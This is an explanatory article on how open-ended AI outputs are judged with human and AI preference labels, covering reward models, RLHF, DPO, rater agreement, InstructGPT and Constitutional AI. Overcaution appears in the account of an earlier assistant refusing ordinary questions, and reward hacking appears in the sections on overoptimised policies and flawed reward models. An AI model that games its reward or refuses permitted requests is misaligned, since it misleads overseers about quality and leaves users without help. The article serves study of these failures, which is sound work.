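# Judging open-ended AI outputs with human preference labels and AI feedback

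## How answers are judged when there is no answer key

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they continue and answer text. Many of the tasks people give them are open-ended, meaning they have no answer key. A summary, a piece of advice or a short story can be good in many ways, and no mechanical test separates the good ones from the bad. To train a model on open-ended tasks, or to find out which of two models does them better, developers take two answers to the same prompt (the text of the request), ask a judge which is better, and record the choice as a preference label. The judge may be a person, called a rater, or an AI judge, which is a second language model instructed to compare answers. Preference labels are the data used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026) attributes the success of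 ChatGPT's release to RLHF in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

If a user asks for 17 times 24, a program can compare the reply with 408 and return a 1 or a 0. This check takes little computation and can be repeated as often as needed. Developers train models on checks of this kind, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the user instead asks for a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died, a program can check that the letter has the colleague's name right and fits on a page, but not whether the second paragraph is kind or merely smooth. Comparing the letter with a stored example would not help, since an equally good letter might share hardly a sentence with it. Lambert illustrates the problem with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he got from two chatbots in 2025. He asks which is better and how a reader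 would tell, a difficulty that does not arise with a factual question such as who is president of the United States.

Developers could pay people to write good letters and train the model to imitate them, and they do something like this early in training. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that good examples are expensive and that tone or politeness is hard to capture in a single "correct" response. More importantly, it notes that people often find it much easier to compare two drafts than to write the ideal one. Some developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and score each answer on each one. The most common practice is still to show a rater two answers and ask which is better.

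### Why compare two answers and not score one

Scores out of five are hard to compare across raters because raters use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Some annotators gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 a tenth of the time, and at least one did so 81% of the time. When the annotators compared pairs instead, their rankings came modestly closer to the group's. The correlation of each annotator's ranking with the consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. Annotators still differed in how often they called a tie, with some never doing so and others doing so for a quarter of the pairs.

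The gain from comparing letters in pairs likely comes from relying less on memory. Someone who scores two hundred letters one at a time has to remember and apply the same standard throughout, and *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) cites evidence that such a standard drifts. Someone who sees two letters side by side can judge them against each other instead.

The modern form of the practice goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, who were training simulated robots and Atari players, not language models. Their raters watched two clips of a second or two each and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these choices, gathered in under an hour, although it is hard to write a scoring formula for a backflip by hand. The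 researchers chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested whether the algorithm learned better from comparisons than from scores, using a program that knew the true score in place of a person. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither method won consistently on the Atari games, so the stronger argument for comparisons is that people give them more consistently.

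AI judges show a similar pattern, with exceptions. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like model answers sound in 47 languages, AI judges gave substantially more reliable grades when they saw both answers at once, even though they still graded each answer separately. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports a test on 300 situations in which two AI judges rated particular traits of the advice. They agreed on the direction of 88% of pairs when they compared each answer with a reference, and 75% when they scored answers separately. For overall quality, however, separate scores were more reliable.

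A comparison also discards information. If both letters are bad, one still wins, and the label doesn't record how bad they were. Lambert warns that the "chosen" answer in a dataset is often incorrect and merely the better of those the rater saw. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) found in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* that ordinary scores gave more reliable overall rankings of models. Comparisons were good at identifying strong models that such scores underrate, especially where quality is hard to define, but needed more verdicts when ties were frequent. The two formats may also measure different things. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher number.

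### From a label to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a great many answers, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Raters could not read them all, so developers use the preference labels to build a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score in the raters' place.

The bridge from verdicts to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a hidden score, r_A for letter A and r_B for letter B. Then

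P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

where P is the probability that a rater picks A, and the sigmoid is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If letter A scores 1 more than letter B, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work the same way: the difference between two players' Elo points gives the odds of a win.

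The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their reward scores. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same probability as scores of 101 and 100, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, cautions against reading a raw reward score as an absolute measure of quality. For example, a score of 4 for a condolence letter and a score of 2 for a recipe do not show that the letter is better.

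To make a reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust it to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the labels:

loss = −log sigmoid( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the rater preferred (w for winner), y_l is the one the rater rejected, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and log is the natural logarithm. In the earlier example of the two letters, if the reward model scores A one point above B and the rater preferred A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater preferred B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Each training step moves the scores in the direction that lowers the loss, so they change a lot after a confident wrong prediction and very little after a confident right one.

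The formula is an assumption about people that developers seldom test. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) says much of the field has adopted it "(unconsciously)". Under the formula, the chance of a mistake falls toward zero as the gap grows, but a tired rater can hit the wrong button on any pair. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 however large the gap.

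With the reward model in place, developers turn to the policy, their name for the model that is learning to write better answers. They look for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts x and the answers y that the policy writes. π (pi) is the policy, expressed as the probability it gives each possible answer, and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the log of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. β (beta) sets how strongly that movement is penalized. If β is 0.1 and training has made a certain letter ten times as probable, the deduction for that letter is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, so the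 change is worthwhile only if the letter's reward exceeds that of the alternatives by more than 0.23.

The KL penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements, and is accurate only for answers like those they saw. A policy trained to score highly will drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the game of Pong. When they collected verdicts only at the start of training, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Overoptimisation means raising the reward score past the point where real quality stops improving. The KL penalty limits this and also keeps the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer, but it does not correct the reward model.

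Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to solve the objective above for the reward. The reward is β times the log of the ratio between the best policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, plus a term that cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces r in the loss with this scaled log-ratio and trains the policy directly on the preference labels, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

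A preference label captures only a small part of the rater's judgement. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of two answers to a medical prompt. The label records which answer the rater preferred, but it does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same person would choose between two longer answers. The trained model has to extrapolate the rest.

### Two uses and two kinds of judge

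Verdicts like those used in training can also be used to assess models. Two finished models answer the same prompts, judges compare the answers, and the result is reported as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats the other's. Judges can see the same screen whether their verdicts are used for training or assessment. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and Lambert says a company may use those clicks for training or only to compare models.

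Consistent bias in raters' verdicts does more harm than random error, especially when the verdicts are used for training. If raters pick the wrong answer one time in six, at random, a model that deserves to win 70% of comparisons will win about 63%. The margin shrinks, but the models stay in the same order, and more verdicts will make the estimate steadier. If raters favour long answers regardless of merit, the damage to an assessment is limited to ranking a wordy model too high. In training, the same bias becomes part of the reward, and the policy learns to write long answers.

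Both training and assessment can use human or AI judges. Training against an AI judge's labels or scores is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). An AI judge costs far less than human judges and does not tire, but its verdicts are useful only to the extent that they match those of the people the answers are meant to serve. Using the same AI judge for both training and assessment is also risky, because answers that fit the judge's biases will then look like improvements.

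### Agreement, disagreement and error

Researchers usually assess the quality of verdicts by giving the same pairs to two judges and measuring the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs on which both give the same verdict. The error rate is the share of verdicts that are wrong. Measuring it requires an independent standard of what is right, which open-ended tasks lack. People therefore use agreement as a substitute, but it is a poor one unless certain conditions hold.

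The simplest correction is for luck. Two raters who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. Kappa, a statistic from medicine and psychology, measures agreement beyond that level:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e the rate to expect by chance. With 73% agreement, which is close to what OpenAI has measured among its paid raters, and 50% by chance, kappa is 0.23/0.50, or 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck. There are several versions, which differ in how they define luck, as Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain. The plainest assumes a fair coin. Cohen's kappa, the one that AI researchers mostly report, instead gives each rater a coin weighted by how often that rater used each verdict, so two raters who both pick the left-hand answer 90% of the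 time get little credit for agreeing.

Ties can make Cohen's kappa and percent agreement differ widely. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, compared an AI judge with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese on roughly 100 pairs per language. Cohen's kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66. On pairs that neither called a tie, the judge and the speaker picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. The study concludes that disagreement is confined to ties. This slightly overstates the result, since they still disagreed on 7 to 12% of those pairs, and one speaker cannot represent everyone who speaks a language.

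Under strong assumptions one can get from agreement to error. Suppose that every pair has one truly better letter, that each rater finds it with probability p, and that the raters' slips are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)² = 0.46, which equals kappa. So 2p − 1 is about 0.68 and p is about 0.84. On these assumptions, a rater who agrees with a colleague 73% of the time is right 84% of the time. (The equation has a second solution, p = 0.16, so agreement alone cannot rule out that both raters are usually wrong.) If three raters vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are. This has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.93, so the error rate falls from 16% with one rater to 7% with three.

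This is encouraging, and a good deal of practice relies on it by collecting several verdicts, taking the majority and treating the rest as noise. But the result depends on the assumptions, even where a better answer does exist. If the better letter is obvious to every rater in 46% of pairs, and the letters in the other 54% are so close that everyone guesses, two raters still agree 73% of the time. Each is now right only 73% of the time, and so is a majority of three, because combining guesses on the close pairs doesn't make them more accurate. Shared mistakes do even more harm, because raters who all mistake length for quality will agree often while making the same errors.

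The calculation fails when raters disagree because their tastes differ. Suppose that 84 readers in 100 want a short, plain letter of condolence, 16 want a long, warm one, and every rater reports their own preference perfectly. Two raters drawn at random will agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), just as before, though nobody has made an error. A majority of three will pick the short letter 93% of the time, but that figure now measures how reliably a small vote finds the larger group, not whether the choice is right. The Bradley-Terry formula turns an 84 to 16 split into a score gap of about 1.7 in favour of the short letter whether the 16 were careless or had different preferences, and the policy will then write short letters to all 100. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the general point that pooling the labels determines which readings of the task remain visible to the learning system.

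Whether disagreement between labellers is a mistake depends on the task. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) place labelling tasks on a scale. It runs from counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document, where a dissenting answer is a mistake, to deciding whether a remark is sexist, where people must draw on their own experience and their differences are part of what one wants to learn. Judging a condolence letter is near the subjective end, although everyone would agree that getting the name wrong makes the letter worse. Kraus and Kroll also retell a warning about forcing agreement, in which researchers in Los Angeles wrote such tight rules for grading television violence that their coders agreed closely but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

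One way to separate carelessness from taste is to show the same rater the same pair again some weeks later. In the example where raters slip 16% of the time, a rater whose slips occur afresh will repeat the earlier verdict on only 73% of pairs. In the example of pure taste, the rater will repeat every verdict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference datasets should include such checks, because survey researchers have long found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Random slips alone should have largely cancelled out, so the inconsistent raters must have leaned in some direction. Repeating pairs does not reveal when raters interpret the question differently.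 A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean comforting will each be perfectly consistent but keep disagreeing about the condolence letter. In that case, Ghafouri and colleagues advise fixing the instructions.

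## OpenAI's summaries and InstructGPT: training on paid human comparisons

Companies publish little about how they collect preference labels, and two older OpenAI papers remain among the fullest public accounts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to nearly any prompt that customers submitted to OpenAI's models, and called the result InstructGPT. In both projects, OpenAI first trained a model to imitate answers written by people. Paid raters then compared the model's outputs, and OpenAI used their choices to train a reward model. Finally, it trained the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

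### Hiring and instructing the raters

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues collected 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). More than half came from a single forum about relationships. The researchers defined a good summary as one they would judge good themselves. They could not make tens of thousands of comparisons on their own, so they hired raters to choose the summaries the researchers would have chosen, rather than the ones the raters preferred.

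In an earlier project, raters favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the model learned to write summaries that the raters thought good and the researchers thought poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore managed their raters closely. They recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid by the hour rather than by the comparison. In a paid trial, new raters sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Their instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, with no fixed rule for trading them off.

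Before comparing two summaries, a rater read them without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that the rater would have missed after reading the post. The rater then read the post and marked a nine-point scale from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. Some pairs were still hard to judge. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary covered both the dress and her trouble with the bridal party, but wrongly said she doubted whether to try dresses on. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second.

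For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels and a score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. Among the 19 raters who later answered a survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three-quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models follow the preferences of the contractors and of the researchers who wrote their instructions, not "human values" in general.

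The instructions for InstructGPT's raters asked for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, but the priorities changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness first when labelling the data used to train the reward model. When assessing the finished models, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was what they really cared about.

Raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 on its own screen and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it ignored the instruction or gave harmful advice. On a final screen, they ranked all the answers to the prompt from best to worst and were encouraged to mark ties when answers seemed equally good.

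### From rankings to a reward model

Each ranking covered between four and nine answers. K answers make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Ranking saves a lot of labour because a rater can produce 36 preference labels by reading nine answers once.

The 36 labels are not independent, however, because each of the nine answers appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned those examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging the Bradley-Terry loss over them. The reward model scores each answer once, and the loss compares the nine scores in all 36 pairs. Averaging also prevents a prompt with nine answers from counting six times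 as much as a prompt with four. The researchers dropped ties. A ranking also cannot record the inconsistency of a rater who, judging pairs separately, might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The summary project produced 64,832 comparisons, which OpenAI released and Google later used to test AI labels against human ones. For InstructGPT, raters ranked answers to 33,207 training prompts, about four-fifths of them from customers. These rankings yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. InstructGPT also used about 13,000 prompts with example answers for the imitation stage and 31,000 unlabeled prompts for reinforcement learning. Over 96% of the data was in English.

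Most comparisons in both projects had only one rater. Where several people judged the same comparison, InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same firms without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not clearly make raters more consistent. In the summary project, raters agreed with each other on 72% of the training pairs. Agreement was about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs and 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time.

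Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether more raters would help. Taking the most common verdict of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Random mistakes by raters would have raised it to about 78%, so the disagreements probably did not all come from pairs on which everyone was guessing. However, the figures would be the same if a fixed minority of raters had different tastes. OpenAI still paid for only one verdict on most pairs, because it could then cover more pairs for the same money.

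To test whether the InstructGPT reward model had learned only the habits of the raters it was trained on, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the preferences of raters they had not seen, against 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. The drop is small, but all five groups were hired through the same process. With an accuracy near 70%, the reward model agrees with raters about as often as another rater would. This is well below the roughly 84% that a model would reach by always predicting the majority view, if raters' errors were random.

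The summary project examined the errors more directly by having raters make small edits to improve existing summaries. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a second group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, those rates fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. On posts from a forum where users tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, the smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher if someone added "What should I do?" to the end. Most of its training posts came from relationship forums, where that question is common.

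### What the training gained

Raters compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with those the users had written. They preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, and the usual measure of its size) 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters reached about 70%, or about 65% after correcting for its longer summaries.

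Stiennon and colleagues did not compare their method with spending the same money on well-written example summaries, which they thought would be too expensive. Their result shows that feedback improved a model trained on ordinary Reddit summaries, but training on better summaries might have produced some of the same gain.

In the InstructGPT paper's best-known result, raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples of following instructions. Raters who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should only use information from the source, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information,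 compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

GPT-3 started at a disadvantage because it was trained to continue text from the internet, not to carry out requests. Part of InstructGPT's lead came from imitation training, which was enough on its own to beat GPT-3. Training on comparisons then added a further clear gain. Feedback training for the largest InstructGPT took under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. It made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training.

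Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the labelling instructions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, then listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball and the material the pumpkin is made of. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges on easy questions like this one because they told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

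### When a higher reward makes answers worse

Hedging is a mild example of a policy learning quality as the reward model measures it. To test the effect of much stronger optimization, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time so that the policy could move further from its starting point. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones.

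With light training, raters liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With heavier training, their preference fell while the predicted preference kept rising. With the heaviest training, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the raters' preferences. The paper's main models had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from their starting point, while one overoptimised policy had reached 250. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with an abusive plea for help. Its summaries of different posts, about a broken fridge or a roommate's rent, followed the same template, down to the misspelling and the strings of question marks. They still gave the rough gist, at length, which may be why they scored so highly with a reward model that favoured long summaries and requests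 for advice.

Tracing this curve with human raters is expensive because each point requires many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the "gold" reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score during optimisation. The proxies approximate the gold model in the way that reward models in general approximate human judgement.

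They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n involves no training, but it still shifts the distribution of answers, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 gives a divergence of about 6. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

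best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The score R starts at zero. α describes how quickly optimisation raises the score at first, β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces the gain, and both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the score peaks at α²/(4β). The formula gives a score of zero again at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

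Larger reward models and more labels both raised the peak and slowed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Collecting four times as many labels helped, but training on the same labels four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The two peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner.

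In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The KL penalty, a standard part of the training objective, only limited that movement, as stopping training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty helps developers stop near the highest gold score but does not raise that score.

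Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both following a bell curve. Picking high-scoring answers then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and on average

gain in quality = gain in score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. The policy ends up worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means higher quality on average. Since the gold score actually fell, the errors must have had some other shape. Answers far from the training data that the reward model badly overrates, such as the garbled Reddit summaries, would have that effect.

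The gold model is also a stand-in for human raters. It is a trained network with its own faults, and its labels in this experiment contained no random errors. Stiennon and colleagues' curve, made with real raters, has fewer points but supports the same broad conclusion.

Newer models have not removed the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and as many as 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how far a given number of labels can take a policy. The achievable improvement grew roughly as

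√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Once K passes log M, further optimisation cannot be expected to improve the answers and may make them worse. The logarithm also makes progress by buying labels very slow. If labels are the limiting factor, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the achievable gain by only about 9%, leaving constants aside. The formula fitted well across proxy sizes, with noisy labels as well as clean ones, and both for best-of-n and for a second method of optimisation.

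*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model to exploit. The decline can begin there before training has gone through the data once. The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Reward models can have simple faults, and one described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained an apology.

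### How the way of asking changes the verdict

The reward model learns from human judgements that can change with the way they are collected. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had the same answers judged in two ways. In one, people scored each answer from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two answers and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers converted the scores into preferences, so that a 5 against a 4 counted as a win for the first answer, and compared them with the direct choices. The two sets of preferences conflicted in 58% of 500 comparisons, and in 59.4% of 42,000 when GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, did the judging.

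These rates are close to the 67% expected from choosing at random among three equally likely verdicts, but they overstate how often people reverse themselves. A tie in one format and a preference in the other counts as a conflict, and ties are common when most answers score 5 or 6. For the AI judge, the researchers also recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order of the two answers. Most conflicts involved answers that people saw as close in quality. Still, part of the difference seems to come from what people valued in each format. People scoring an answer alone tended to reward the amount of information in it, while people comparing two answers paid more attention to accuracy.

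The format can also affect which trained model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI judge's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each for best-of-n sampling. When people compared answers directly, the comparison-trained system led the original model by 11.2 percentage points, and the score-trained system led by 5.3. When people scored answers instead, the leads were 4 and 5 points respectively. That difference is small, but training on comparisons no longer had an advantage. A developer who trains and assesses in the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

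People also sometimes change their minds when they judge the same pair of answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one of which used their personal details. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the pairs (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

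With 75 comparisons, the true rate of self-agreement could easily be ten points higher or lower, and ten people is a small sample. The task was also unusual, because how much people value a personal touch may depend on their mood. Still, these people agreed with themselves no more often than OpenAI's raters agreed with each other. If that were typical, much of the disagreement between raters would come from individuals judging inconsistently rather than from lasting differences in taste.

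The study therefore built its reward model only on clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 usable judgements. By contrast, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that low-confidence judgements were less useful than confident ones but still improved the reward model, and that leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help. With tens of thousands of labels, random errors largely cancel out, and a weak preference still carries some information. Errors cancel out less in a small dataset, and labels need to be more dependable in a test set than in training data.

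### What comparisons cost now

Raters spent thousands of hours producing Stiennon and colleagues' training labels, and the researchers also spent considerable time on them. Developers now commonly buy such labels from specialist companies. Lambert describes a typical small contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions, and the ones OpenAI published for InstructGPT are still a popular example. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. If they are not, the deliveries continue anyway, and the team pays for comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of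 dollars on labels that no final model used.

Buyers cannot rely on labels collected early, because the most useful comparisons are between answers from the model in training or a closely related one. This follows from overoptimisation, since a reward model is dependable only for answers like those it learned from, and each round of training changes how the policy writes. For example, Meta collected labels for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Each stage needs raters who are available at the right time, and buyers have to book them weeks ahead for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding.

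These fresh labels are also harder to give. In the summary project, raters agreed with each other on 71% of pairs from the larger model before feedback training and on about 60% afterwards, though the second figure comes from few comparisons. The reward model's agreement with raters also fell, from 70% to 62%. A better policy produces fewer obviously bad answers, so raters must choose between two decent ones. As the model improves, each label provides less information for the same price.

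Little of this data is public. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's Nemotron team has published the largest recent releases, including HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), which contains human labels for a range of tasks and languages. Other teams can train reward models on these datasets, but the answers being compared come from other models, so the labels are less informative about the mistakes their own models make. Many teams new to RLHF avoid the expense of collecting human labels by using ready-made reward models or having an AI judge produce the labels.

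## Constitutional AI: an AI labels harmlessness from written principles

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, turned to an AI judge in 2022, and cost was only one of its reasons. It had already trained an assistant on two kinds of human labels. For helpfulness, crowdworkers made ordinary requests and chose the more helpful of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to bait the assistant into producing something harmful, a practice called red teaming, and compared its answers for harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept the helpfulness labels but replaced all the harmlessness labels with a language model's judgments, based on a short list of written principles called a constitution.

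### The trouble with human harmlessness labels

The earlier assistant had learned to evade questions. When a user asked about the best career path for a woman, it said it was unable to respond. Once a user had raised something objectionable, it could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attribute this to their crowdworkers, who rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. Raters who consider only which answer is less harmful will prefer "I can't answer that" to almost any real attempt at a reply. Anthropic (2023) later wrote that an assistant that gave this reply to everything would be harmless and completely useless.

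Red teaming is also unpleasant work, and the researchers hoped that AI feedback would make an "army" of human red teamers unnecessary. They wanted to change the assistant's aims without collecting new labels each time. They also thought people might need help supervising future systems that match or exceed human ability at a task.

*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* also criticizes human labels for their lack of transparency. Even when a company publishes its labels, nobody can read tens of thousands of them and work out what values they reflect, whereas anyone can read a page of principles.

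First, the researchers tested whether language models could recognise the better of two answers. They used 221 pairs from earlier work, on which models already scored above 90%, and wrote 217 harder ones, including some in which a harmless and helpful answer should beat an evasive one. When the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, reasoned step by step before choosing, they scored close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The researchers ranked the answers themselves, so a high score means agreement with Anthropic's staff.

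### Critique and revision

The first stage starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it helps with nearly any request. The researchers gave it 182,831 red-team prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model the rest. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it. The researchers then ask the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Next they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advises against the hacking. The researchers drop the model's critique and attach the new answer to the original question.

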